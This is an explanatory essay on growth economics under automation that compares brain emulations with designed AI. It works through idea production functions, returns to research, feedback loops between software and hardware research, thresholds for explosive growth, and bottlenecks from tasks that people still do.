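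Hanson replied that the same objection would have ruled out farming and industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. A city or country that removed the obstacles to ems might quickly dominate the world, so somebody would have a strong reason to try. The economist Arnold Kling, writing at Econlib (2008), doubts that anyone can emulate a brain apart from the body it learned in. But he makes a similar point about the scale of the change, noting that the growth of the past fifty years would have seemed ridiculously fast in 1500.

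These replies are a good answer to the claim that much faster growth is impossible, but they are less convincing about monthly doubling. Hanson himself says the change to farming took a few thousand years and the change to industry a few hundred. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he suggests that the next change could take about five years from the first noticeable speed-up. In that case, governments and companies would have to remove the bottlenecks far faster than people did during the earlier changes.

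The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* also raises a technical objection to models in which machines replace all human labour, so that output depends only on things that factories can make. If doubling all of these things exactly doubles output, growth can continue at a steady pace without new technology. If output even slightly less than doubles, growth eventually slows, and if it more than doubles, growth accelerates without limit. The prediction therefore depends on a number that nobody knows precisely. Hanson's formal model is sensitive in the same way, since raising its exponents by one-fifth cut the doubling time from 18 months to less than six.

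The factory argument holds only if each new generation of factories copies itself as quickly as the last. Hanson thinks this could continue for a while, because an em economy would have room to expand before it ran short of land and raw materials. At a 2012 talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, an audience member asked whether such rapid change might tear the economy apart. Hanson answered that his forecast assumes ems find ways to adapt, and that otherwise he would have to predict slower growth.

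## From more researchers to faster innovation

Hanson's formal model takes the rate of technical progress as given, so we can't use it to work out how much a larger research workforce would add. For that, economists use an *idea production function*, an equation that links research effort and existing knowledge to the rate of technical progress. The usual version comes from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, the Stanford economist. With A for the level of technology and L for research effort:

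growth rate of A = constant × L^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how well added effort works in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling it raises the rate by only about 40 percent, because researchers partly repeat each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast progress gets harder as technology advances. If β is 1, the same number of researchers produces half the growth rate once technology has doubled.

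Romer's 1990 model amounts to setting β to zero. A fixed number of researchers then keeps technology growing at a constant rate, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate permanently. American growth has not followed this pattern. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) assembles Census Bureau data in which companies' real research spending has tripled since 1977, while growth in sales per worker has stayed fairly flat. Jones introduced β to explain the same pattern in earlier data.

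### Ten times as many researchers

Suppose research effort grows by n percent a year. The term L^λ then grows by λ × n percent a year, which pushes the growth rate of technology up. Meanwhile A^(−β) shrinks by about β percent for every 1 percent that technology improves, which pulls the growth rate back down. Growth settles at the rate g where the two effects cancel:

λ × n = β × g

g = (λ/β) × n = r × n

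The ratio λ/β is the *returns to research*, or r (not the discount rate r used earlier). It is the long-run percentage gain in technology from 1 percent more research effort.

The same balance determines the level of technology. While growth is steady, L^λ × A^(−β) is constant, so A^β rises in proportion to L^λ, and A in proportion to L^r. If the workforce suddenly becomes ten times larger and then keeps growing at its old rate, technology grows faster until it is 10^r times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, then returns to its old growth rate.

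Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use an r of about 0.32 for the whole American economy, which they take from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* With that value:

- Ten times as many researchers, once, eventually make technology 10^0.32, or about 2.1, times as advanced.
- A research workforce that grows by 4 percent a year sustains technical progress of about 1.3 percent a year.
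- A research workforce that grows by 40 percent a year sustains about 13 percent.

So a single large increase in the number of researchers produces a burst of progress that fades. How quickly the gain arrives depends on λ, even if r stays the same. The table shows the level of technology after a tenfold increase in the research workforce, as a multiple of what it would have been without the increase. The workforce grows by 4 percent a year both before and after the increase.

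| Years after the increase | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.55 | 1.24 |
| 20 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Long run | 2.09 | 2.09 |

When λ is 1, technical progress jumps from 1.3 to nearly 13 percent a year, but falls back to about 3 percent within ten years. Growth stays fast only if the number of researchers keeps growing fast, which a human population can't do.

Machines might greatly expand the research workforce. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, since updated), a review, starts from an estimate that a human brain performs about 10^15 computations a second. If AI software were as capable and efficient as a brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. Using every chip this way would double the research workforce, which with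 an r of 0.32 would make technology only 25 percent more advanced in the long run. But the stock of chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. Three more years at that pace would bring the combined workforce to 13 times its present size and make technology 2.3 times as advanced in the long run.

### Why researchers seem to achieve less than they used to

These results depend heavily on r. Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. For the whole economy, they measure technology by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. For particular fields, they use more direct measures, such as crop yields, life expectancy and computer chip density. In every area they studied, research effort had risen substantially and research productivity had fallen sharply. Doubling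 chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

If growth is steady and only research affects it, r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. We can estimate only this ratio from the data. As Trammell and Korinek point out, we can't tell from it whether λ and β are both high or both low. In the table above, most of the gain arrives within 20 years if they are high, but takes 50 if they are low.

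Research productivity can fall even when r is high. The number of semiconductor researchers has grown about a fifth as fast as chips have improved, which implies an r of about 5 if none of the improvement came from discoveries made elsewhere. With an r of 5, an 18-fold increase in researchers corresponds to a nearly two-million-fold improvement in chips. Each doubling became much harder, but the extra researchers still produced many doublings, far more than extra researchers have produced in the economy as a whole.

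Fort and colleagues dispute the claim that ideas have become harder to find. They matched patents to American companies of every size, whereas earlier work often relied on manufacturers or companies listed on the stock market. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending fell among listed companies but rose among companies as a whole, as did counts of breakthrough patents. In the late 1970s, a 10 percent increase in a company's research spending came with about 2.5 percent more patents; by the 2010s, it came with nearly 5 percent more. The link between growth in a company's patents and growth in its sales per worker stayed about as strong as before. But the growth in sales per worker that patents did not account for declined, particularly after 2002.

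This is good evidence against the view that inventors are running out of things to invent, though patents cover only some ideas and the study does not establish causes. It is weaker evidence against a positive β, because the economists compare percentage growth in a company's stock of patents with percentage growth in its sales per worker. A company with 1,000 patents needs ten times as many new ones as a company with 100 to grow its stock by the same percentage. Steady growth could therefore require more new patents every year even if each one were as easy to get as ever.

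If something other than research has been holding growth down, however, 0.32 is too low. Suppose regulation or weaker competition has cost half a percentage point of growth a year while research effort grew by 4 percent. Then research was producing growth of 1.8 percent a year rather than 1.3, and r is about 0.45. Ten times as many researchers would make technology 2.8 times as advanced. Fort and colleagues also suggest that the missing growth may partly reflect weaker spillovers, with companies gaining less from each other's ideas than they once did. In that case, machine researchers might produce many inventions whose benefits went largely to their owners.

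The estimate of 0.32 may also be too low for machines because the average ability of researchers probably fell as more people went into research, so research capacity grew less than the number of researchers. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that r would be about 0.6 without this decline. The owner of an em or an AI system can avoid it by copying only the best researcher available. With an r of 0.6, a tenfold increase in researchers makes technology about four times as advanced.

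### When output pays for more researchers

So far the model has taken the number of researchers as given. Human researchers come from the population, and better technology does not make the population grow faster. Machine researchers are manufactured, so when better technology raises output, some of the extra output pays for more of them.

Take the case where machines do all the research but production still needs people. A 1 percent improvement in technology raises output by 1 percent. If a fixed share of output goes on machine researchers, their number also rises by 1 percent, which improves technology by a further r percent, and so on. The total gain is:

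1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

When r is one-third, the loop turns every 1 percent improvement into 1.5 percent. Trammell and Korinek accordingly find that automating research raises long-run growth in technology from one-third to one-half of the population growth rate. The gain is modest. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, technology improves by 0.5 percent a year instead of 0.33 percent.

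If r is above 1, each round of the loop is larger than the last and the sum has no limit. This is *explosive growth*, in which the growth rate keeps rising without limit. Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two forms of it in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises forever but is finite on any given date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite on a particular date because each doubling takes so much less time than the one before. If the first doubling took ten years, the second five, the third two and a half, and so on, infinitely many doublings would fit into twenty years. No real economy could do this, so the model must stop applying before that date.

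Nor does an explosion in this sense have to happen soon. The simplest equation for it is:

growth rate of A = A^φ

Here φ is the percentage by which the growth rate rises when technology improves by 1 percent. An economy that starts growing at rate g reaches the point where growth becomes infinite after 1/(φ × g) years. Starting from 2 percent growth, this takes 50 years if φ is 1 and 100 years if φ is 0.5. For the first decade or two, the explosion would look like a modest rise in growth.

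Aghion and colleagues get a Type II explosion from automating research alone, but only by assuming what amounts to an r above 1. They acknowledge that evidence on falling research productivity points the other way. If research is getting harder because the supply of undiscovered ideas is running out, AI may find the remaining ideas faster, but it does not add to the supply. They note, however, that research may be getting harder partly because researchers must learn more and more before they reach the edge of their field. A machine that could absorb far more knowledge than a person would escape this "burden of knowledge", which would lower β. Ems would escape only some of it, because a copy needs no new education but still has the memory and attention of a single human brain.

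### Why automating production matters more

Automating production has a much larger effect in these models because, as in Hanson's, factories can then make their own workers. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the hardware for one AI worker would cost about $15,000 if the software were as efficient as the brain. At that price, an economy that invested 20 percent of its output would grow by more than 30 percent a year, even if technology did not improve. They define "explosive growth" as growth above 30 percent a year, not as growth that accelerates without limit.

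If technology improves as well, machines build machines at an ever faster rate. Scarce land and minerals slow this down, but perhaps not by much. Trammell and Korinek use the formula:

growth of output = growth of technology / (1 − machines' share of income)

Machines' share of income is about a third today. If production needed only machines and natural resources, and resources earned 5 percent of income, machines' share would be 95 percent. With technology improving by 1.3 percent a year in both cases, output growth would rise from about 2 percent to 26 percent a year.

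Trammell and Korinek expect automated research to matter more than a comparison of long-run growth rates suggests. Spending on computers and similar equipment is less than 2 percent of American output, so it could rise many times over before the economy ran short of people to build chips. That would allow a long period of fast progress, which would probably produce better robots. Automating research could therefore bring the automation of production forward by years.

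The two kinds of automation also reinforce each other, and neither has to be complete. Aghion and colleagues show that growth can explode even while people still do some of the work in both factories and laboratories. In a common version of the model, where each input's weight stays fixed however much of it the economy uses, growth explodes if:

share of production done by machines + r × share of research done by machines > 1

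With r at 0.32, machines that did all the research but only a third of production would score 0.65, and growth would not explode. At 70 percent of production and all of research, the score is 1.02. At 85 percent of production and half of research, it is 1.01. Machines that did all the production would need to do only a little of the research. (The published proof of this result contains a mistake. In the margin of a corrected copy, Charles Jones credits Trammell with finding it and links to an "elegant" new proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.)

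The fixed weights matter a great deal because if the economy can't make up for a shortage of one kind of work by doing more of another, the tasks left to people limit growth, and growth explodes only when machines can do every task.

All these results also depend on someone continuing to pay for research. A company recovers the cost of an invention in the years before a better one replaces it. If machines make inventions arrive much faster, those years shrink to months, and the research may no longer be worth its cost. Aghion and colleagues describe a case in which growth falls because machines speed up the first stage of each invention while people must still pay for the second. Society would still gain from research that companies couldn't profit from, so governments would have a reason to fund it.

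### More researchers or better ones

Most growth models count machine researchers as if they were people, which suits ems well. An em of a good chemist is as good as that chemist. Cheaper chips or more efficient emulation software would increase the number of ems, and Hanson expects engineers to find useful adjustments to their minds, but the thousandth copy is much like the first. Designed AI systems get better as well as more numerous. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the latest detailed treatment, combine the two effects in one formula:

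effective researchers = K × C^γ

K is the computing power that runs the researchers, so it stands for their number. C is their capability, and γ sets how much extra capability contributes compared with extra copies. For ems, K grows but C hardly changes.

The economists measure C with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI systems' scores on many tests. Older estimates of γ range from 0.15 to 0.3, so one more point on the index is worth 16 to 35 percent more copies. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. By this formula, the improvement was worth 11 to 120 times as many copies of the older model. The range is wide, and the estimates of γ combine studies of different tasks and older systems, but even the low end suggests that a fixed-quality em would soon fall behind a designed system that kept improving at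 that pace.

A designed system can also be larger than a brain, whereas a team of ems is a group of separate minds that must explain things to each other. Trammell and Korinek suggest that λ might therefore be higher for designed AI. They also mention a theory in which new ideas come from combining old ones, and ideas get harder to find partly because a human brain can hold only a limited number at once. On that theory, β would be lower for large AI systems but not for ems.

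Improving quality adds another feedback loop, in which better AI finds more efficient ways to train AI, and these make the next system better. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would keep accelerating even if AI companies added no people or computing power. They multiply three quantities: the returns to AI research, the extra research effort from better AI, and the extra capability from more efficient training. The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1.

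They estimate that the returns to research are about 1, because training efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have companies' research staff and computing power. Each doubling of efficiency has added about 4.5 points to the index. For one doubling to lead to another, those 4.5 points must therefore double effective research, or increase it by about 15 percent per point.

The actual figure seems to have been lower. Anthropic's engineers said in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive, up from little or no clear benefit when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. That is an average gain of 9 percent a point over 16 points. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by less than half. The engineers' estimate is probably too high, so the true average is probably lower still. But an average over more than a year hides a rising trend. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that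 the share of its research computing power going to AI that writes code for its own staff had grown a hundredfold in six months. The economists do not rule out that AI will cross the threshold soon.

Crossing it would not necessarily speed up the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the skills that improve AI training, and many of these are easy to test automatically, such as making a program run faster. Cunningham and colleagues call these skills narrow capabilities and distinguish them from the broad capabilities that matter for most economic output. AI could become far better at cutting the cost of its own training but only slightly better at running a factory or a clinical trial. The technology term in the AI industry's equation would then rise very fast while the one for the whole economy barely changed. Narrow progress might still lead to broad progress, for example if a system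 optimizing only for a benchmark score discovered how to learn new skills on the job from very few examples.

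## How progress in one field speeds up others

So far, we have treated technology as a single quantity that researchers improve. In practice, research fields differ a great deal, and they help each other. Faster chips let software engineers test more programs, and better software helps engineers lay out the next chip. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) build such links into a growth model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, growth can explode even if research in every field gets harder as the field advances, because progress in one field can make up for diminishing returns in another.

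### Software and hardware

The simplest version has two fields. S is the efficiency of AI software, or how much work a program does with a given amount of computing. H is the efficiency of hardware, or how much computing a dollar's worth of chips can do. Each field slows itself down as it advances, but speeds up the other:

growth rate of S = constant × H^a × S^(−β_S)

growth rate of H = constant × S^b × H^(−β_H)

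The exponents β_S and β_H measure diminishing returns to ideas in each field. The exponent a is the spillover from hardware to software: the percentage by which software's growth rate rises when chips get 1 percent better. The exponent b is the spillover from software to hardware. Growth explodes if:

β_S × β_H < a × b

Suppose AI software designs a chip that is 1 percent better than the last one. For illustration, let a and b both be 0.5, β_S be 1 and β_H be 0.2. The better chip raises software's growth rate by 0.5 percent, so software can improve by an extra 0.5 percent before diminishing returns cancel the boost. That improvement raises hardware's growth rate by 0.25 percent. Because diminishing returns are mild in hardware, chips can then improve by an extra 1.25 percent before the boost disappears. The first 1 percent improvement in chips has led to another of 1.25 percent, and each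 further round produces a larger gain. If β_H were 0.4, the second improvement in chips would be only 0.63 percent, and the gains would shrink with every round.

In this example, growth in either field would fade if the other stopped advancing. Because the condition multiplies the two β values, a field where progress gets only slightly harder can make up for one where it gets much harder.

The loop needs spillovers in both directions. If b were zero, better chips would still help software, but better software would not help chips. Patent citations between fields are often lopsided, but computing and semiconductors are both among the most-cited fields, which makes them good candidates for such a loop.

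For more fields, the model uses a table of how strongly progress in each field speeds up progress in every other. Cunningham and colleagues explain that growth accelerates if the table's largest eigenvalue is above 1. Roughly, this number shows whether a gain grows or shrinks as it spreads through all the fields.

### How machine workers link the fields

Some spillovers come from shared knowledge, such as a mathematical method that works in two fields. Automation adds a more direct kind, because the same machines can work in any field:

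machine labour = stock of chips × H × S

If software becomes twice as efficient, the existing chips can run twice as many machine researchers. The added researchers can design chips or study batteries, even if the software advance had nothing to do with either field. How much a field benefits depends on what share of its research tasks the machines can do.

Davidson and colleagues call the links between research fields a technological feedback loop. They add an economic feedback loop, in which machine workers raise output and part of the extra output pays for more chips. This loop can run inside a single company long before it affects GDP. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. That revenue can pay for more chips, but for now outside investors provide most of the money these companies spend.

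*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the model, sums up both loops in terms of money. Growth explodes if every dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

### The condition in numbers

With estimates from past data, the condition for explosive growth becomes:

1 × f_S + 5 × f_H + 0.53 × f_A + 1 × f_Y > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that machines take over from people: f_S in software research, f_H in hardware research, f_A in all other research and f_Y in the production of goods and services. Tasks that machines took over long ago do not count.

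The left-hand side, or score, describes one round of the loops. Suppose machine labour grows by 1 percent. If machines do a share f_S of the tasks in software research, total research effort in software rises by f_S percent. The returns to that research are about 1, so software improves by f_S percent. In hardware research, where machines do a share f_H of the tasks, the returns are about 5, so chips improve by 5 × f_H percent.

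Returns in general research are only about 0.32, so technology improves by 0.32 × f_A percent. Better technology also lets the economy build more factories and equipment, which raise output further. Dividing by labour's share of income, about 0.6, accounts for this and gives an output gain of 0.53 × f_A percent. Machines that work in production raise output by f_Y percent after the same adjustment.

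Better software and chips allow the same spending to run more machine workers, and higher output pays for more chips. The sum of the four terms is therefore the percentage by which machine labour grows in the next round. If the sum is more than 1, each round of growth is larger than the last.

Suppose machines take over 13 percent of tasks everywhere:

0.13 + 0.65 + 0.07 + 0.13 = 0.98

This is just below the threshold of about 13.3 percent. Hardware provides two-thirds of the total. Without the software and hardware terms, machines would have to take over about 65 percent of tasks in production and general research before growth exploded.

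Now suppose machines do all software research but only 5 percent of the tasks elsewhere:

1 + 0.25 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 1.33

Software research alone brings the score exactly to the threshold, so a little automation elsewhere is enough to pass it. Davidson and colleagues also simulated how long output would take to become infinite, the point they call a singularity:

| Tasks that machines take over | Score | Time to singularity |
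|---|---|---|
| 15 percent everywhere | 1.13 | about 16 years |
| 20 percent everywhere | 1.51 | about 9 years |
| All software research, 5 percent elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 years |

Growth accelerates soonest in the case with full software automation, although that case doesn't have the highest score. The score shows whether growth accelerates, but the date also depends on how fast the automated fields are already improving. AI software is improving very fast, with training efficiency tripling every year.

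Effects below the threshold can also be large. The researchers calculate that automating 8 percent of tasks everywhere doubles the long-run growth rate of output, and automating about 13 percent removes the limit on growth. This happens because each gain feeds back through the loops and produces further gains. At 4 percent automation, all the rounds together add up to 1.4 times the original gain in machine labour, rising to about ten times at 12 percent.

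In *Discussion of "Is automating AI research enough for a growth explosion?"*, Luk (2025), of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, asks how to reconcile such results with much lower forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, expects AI to raise total factor productivity by a total of only 0.7 percent over ten years. Much of the difference comes from these feedback loops. Acemoglu adds up the savings on tasks that AI takes over but does not count what machine researchers might discover or how many more machines the savings might pay for.

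### How much depends on chips and software

The threshold of 13 percent is low mainly because chips have improved much faster than the number of chip researchers has grown. Luk calculates that the threshold would rise to about 22 percent if the returns to hardware research were 2 instead of 5. There are several reasons to suspect that 5 is too high.

One caveat is that the past trend may not continue. The estimate comes from decades in which engineers kept fitting more transistors on a chip, and that method has physical limits.

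The estimate also attributes all the progress to chip researchers, even though the model is about fields that help each other. If optics or materials science supplied part of that progress, automating chip research alone would not reproduce all of it.

Chip designers have also had help from computers for a long time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions the older feedback loop between better chips and chip-design tools, and suggests that AI may differ because it takes over a growing share of research tasks. But past chip progress already includes the effect of the older loop, so counting only human researchers overstates what they achieved. Suppose chips improved by 35 percent a year while the number of researchers grew by 7 percent, which gives returns of 5. If computers did a tenth of the research work throughout and computing power grew by 40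 percent a year, total research effort grew by about 10 percent. The returns would then be 3.4 and the threshold about 17 percent.

The score for full automation of software research depends much less on the chip estimate, falling only from 1.33 to 1.18 with hardware returns of 2. It depends mainly on the returns to software research, which are also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast AI software improves. One recent estimate is a tenfold gain in efficiency each year, compared with the usual estimate of threefold. Another study, which looked only at pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text), found gains of 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones.

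If research effort tripled each year in all these cases, the results would be:

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Returns to software research | Score with full software automation, 5 percent elsewhere | Threshold if automation is equal everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 0.7 | 14.5% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 1.2 | 13.6% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 1.3 | 13.3% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 2.4 | 11.6% |

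If the lowest estimate is right, automating software research would not cause an explosion, but the threshold for equal automation everywhere would barely change. So the model's two best-known results depend on different evidence. Slower progress in chips would weaken the 13 percent result most, while weak returns to software research would weaken the six-year forecast.

The low figure for small models also suggests that some software advances work well only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough computing power to train a model that can use them. In that case, if training runs stopped growing, capabilities would eventually stop improving, however many algorithms the machine researchers discovered. But researchers may have found algorithms for large training runs because companies were paying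 them to do so. With fixed computing power, they might look for different ones.

The model of Davidson and colleagues includes the chips that run machine workers but not those used to train each new generation of them. Companies would have to divide their chips between the two uses, which would probably slow the loops. The simulations also imply rates of investment that the researchers call unrealistic. Chip factories and power stations take time to build, even when there is enough money to pay for them. The simulated dates therefore suggest that the loops could become strong within years rather than centuries, but they shouldn't be treated as forecasts.

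### Time to go round the loop

The model's equations also assume that every advance immediately starts to help the other fields. In reality, someone has to manufacture a newly designed chip before it can run any digital researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time needed for one cycle of a feedback loop its *generation time*, and shows that it makes a great difference.

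Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, digital researchers run on the computers they are working to speed up. They take two years to double computer speed, then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling. Each later doubling also takes half as long as the one before, so speed becomes infinite after four years, a Type II explosion.

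But suppose a new generation of chips always takes at least six months to make. The digital researchers achieve their first three doublings in three and a half years, as before. After that, speed doubles every six months. At the end of the fourth year, computers are 16 times as fast as they were at the start, rather than infinitely fast. Progress is still extraordinary, but the growth rate is now steady.

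Ord proves that the result holds more generally. If progress comes in steps, it can become infinite by a particular date only if the steps shorten quickly enough and have no minimum duration. If there is a minimum duration, growth can still accelerate for as long as the improvements per step get larger, but output cannot become infinite by any finite date.

Generation times differ greatly between fields. An AI agent can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, while improving pretraining takes months and developing a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips could take decades. Hardware research has the largest weight in the condition but some of the slowest loops, so a score above 1 that comes mainly from hardware could take much longer to affect the economy than the same score from software.

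Ord expects a sequence of phases rather than a singularity. Growth would first speed up as machines replace people in the loop, then continue at a fast but steady rate once the generation time stops falling, and finally level off as technology approaches a limit. Davidson and colleagues don't expect infinite output either, and acknowledge that an economy only slightly above the threshold could take many decades to reach the point where their model breaks down.

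Adding more machine researchers may not speed up research when some steps must wait for others. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. They won't finish in ten minutes, however many join the project, because they must build and test some improvements before they can plan the next. Standard growth models, including the one used here, assume that doubling research effort always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell's model limits how much effort a field can use at once, and only better tools for dividing and combining work can raise that limit.

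If those tools improve as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard result holds. If they improve somewhat more slowly, growth still explodes, but later. If they improve more slowly still, automation raises the growth rate but doesn't make it keep rising forever. Nobody has good evidence on which of these is most likely. Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably cause a technological explosion, but argues that we cannot predict when from past growth rates.

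### When people still do some of the tasks

The basic model, like the one behind Aghion and colleagues' condition, gives the machines' tasks a fixed weight. This means it uses an *elasticity of substitution* (σ) of 1, where σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Davidson and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic and also examine lower values of σ.

For example, suppose a research project takes ten months, with eight months of work by people and two by machines, one after the other. If the machines become 1 percent faster, the project takes 0.2 percent less time. Once they are ten times faster, their part takes only 0.2 months out of 8.2, so another 1 percent increase in speed saves only about 0.02 percent. The machines still do the same tasks, but their share of the project's time has fallen from 20 percent to about 2.4 percent.

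If this happened in every field, the score for an economy with 20 percent automation would fall from 1.51 to 0.18 once machine labour was ten times as plentiful. The researchers call this "endogenous dampening", because the growth of machine labour weakens the loops that produced it. A burst of growth would then fade.

Machines can avoid this by taking over more tasks. In the example, machines that are ten times faster regain their 20 percent weight if they take over about seven of the original ten months of work, while machines that are a hundred times faster have to take over about 9.6. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode despite bottlenecks if machines take over new tasks quickly enough. The condition then depends on how fast automation proceeds compared with how fast the remaining tasks grow in importance, so a single figure such as 13 percent is no longer enough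 to determine whether growth explodes.

In the extension, it also matters whether AI improves in efficiency or in capability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines efficiency as the amount of AI research a system produces per unit of computing on the tasks it can do, and capability as the share of AI research tasks it can do. Greater efficiency adds machine workers, but the tasks AI can't do remain bottlenecks until its capability improves. For example, an AI system that wrote code with a thousandth of the computing would not help much if people still had to choose every experiment.

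A model based on efficiency can also underestimate an intelligence explosion. Ord points out that Davidson and colleagues describe an explosion in the amount of labour rather than in intelligence, and suggests that their result may be a lower bound, since machines could also spend their time making themselves smarter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar point about a standard model in which enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. In reality, no number of students may be enough, and a smarter AI system might find ideas that any number of weaker ones would miss.

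### Where emulations would enter the model

Davidson and colleagues wrote the model for designed AI, but its equations could describe ems too. Ems would also run on chips, and their number would depend on the supply of chips and the efficiency of both the chips and the emulation software. The main differences are the shares of tasks automated and how far the software can improve.

The shares would follow Hanson's picture of the rising sea. With designed AI, f_S might approach 1 while f_Y was still small. With ems, every f would stay close to zero until ems became cheaper than people. All four could then rise quickly together, except that people or robots would still have to do the physical work.

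It might also be easier to assemble a varied research team from ems than from today's AI systems, and that variety could speed up progress. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Scanning several people would provide different ways of thinking from the start, although engineers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

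Software is likely to contribute less to the loop for ems, because their designers have to keep the brain's algorithm and can only run it more efficiently. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the limit on such gains with code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, which can at most double in speed.

Suppose, then, that emulation software doesn't improve at all and that ems take over half the tasks in hardware research, general research and production. In the basic model, the score is:

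0.5 × (5 + 0.53 + 1) = 3.3

This is well above the threshold. With returns to hardware research of 2 instead of 5, the score is still 1.8. But if chips stopped improving as well, it would fall to 0.8 and growth would not explode. Ems would then have to take over about two-thirds of the tasks in production and general research to reach the threshold.

An em economy would therefore depend heavily on progress in chips. Hanson's formal model assumed that computer prices would keep falling, while in this model ems could help lower them. Ems would also have to wait a long time for each new generation of chips, without the quick software improvements that could speed up designed AI. However, they could spend some of their time researching designed AI, which would add a software feedback loop to the economy and might eventually produce workers cheaper than ems.

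## What could hold the gains back

Even with billions of machine researchers, the economy could still grow slowly if something else stayed scarce. A *weak link* is a task that limits total output however well all the other tasks are done. The classic example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had turned brittle in the cold, and better engines or computers would not have saved it.

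Charles Jones applies this idea to the whole economy in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. Computers can invert a matrix, a step in many statistical calculations, almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

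### What unlimited software would be worth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much the economy would gain if machines could do one kind of task without limit. In their model, output Y combines the outputs of many tasks:

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = sum over all tasks of α × (task output)^((σ−1)/σ)

Each α is a task's weight, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Because σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so a task's term shrinks to zero as its output grows without limit. In a competitive economy, the term's share of the sum equals s, the share of all income that pays for the task. Unlimited output of that task therefore leaves 1 − s of the sum, which gives:

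new output / old output = (1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is 1/2, the exponent is −1. Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP, so unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, an increase of about 2 percent. The same rule applies to the ten-month research project described earlier. Machines did a fifth of the work, so infinitely fast machines would finish the project in eight months, multiplying its speed by 1/0.8, an increase of 25 percent.

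The formula gives these gains for other tasks and other values of σ:

| Work that becomes unlimited | Share of income | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Half of all labour | 33% | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Half of all inputs | 50% | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Jones and Tonetti use half of all labour as a rough stand-in for everything a remote worker does at a computer. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a version in which cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs and the gain is 19 percent, which matches a σ of 0.2. This blog post is by the managing editor of the journal that published Charles Jones's essay.

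The answer depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, the average from a review of studies of how easily capital replaces labour. Other recent studies estimate 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat all these numbers as upper limits on σ because firms in the data could also automate more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to swap than tasks are. They also point to computers, whose share of American business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently, even as computing power grew rapidly. This is consistent with a σ below 1, since the price of computing fell faster than its use grew.

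The table also assumes that nothing else changes, so people whose work can now be done for free don't move to other jobs. If they and their equipment could move without loss to the remaining tasks, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1 − s). With σ at 0.3, unlimited cognitive labour would then raise output by 78 percent instead of 19 percent. A programmer can't become an electrician overnight, so the real figure would at first be between the two. Either way, the gain would happen only once and would be small for a technology that did a third of the economy's work for free.

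### Past automation and two simulated futures

Those calculations hold the set of automated tasks fixed. Jones and Tonetti also wanted to know how much growth has come from automating more tasks, but nobody had a record of which tasks machines did in each decade. They therefore asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least a hundred essential tasks in each of several industries, all of which people could in principle do, and to estimate how far machines had taken over each task at various dates.

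By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. In a typical year they took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

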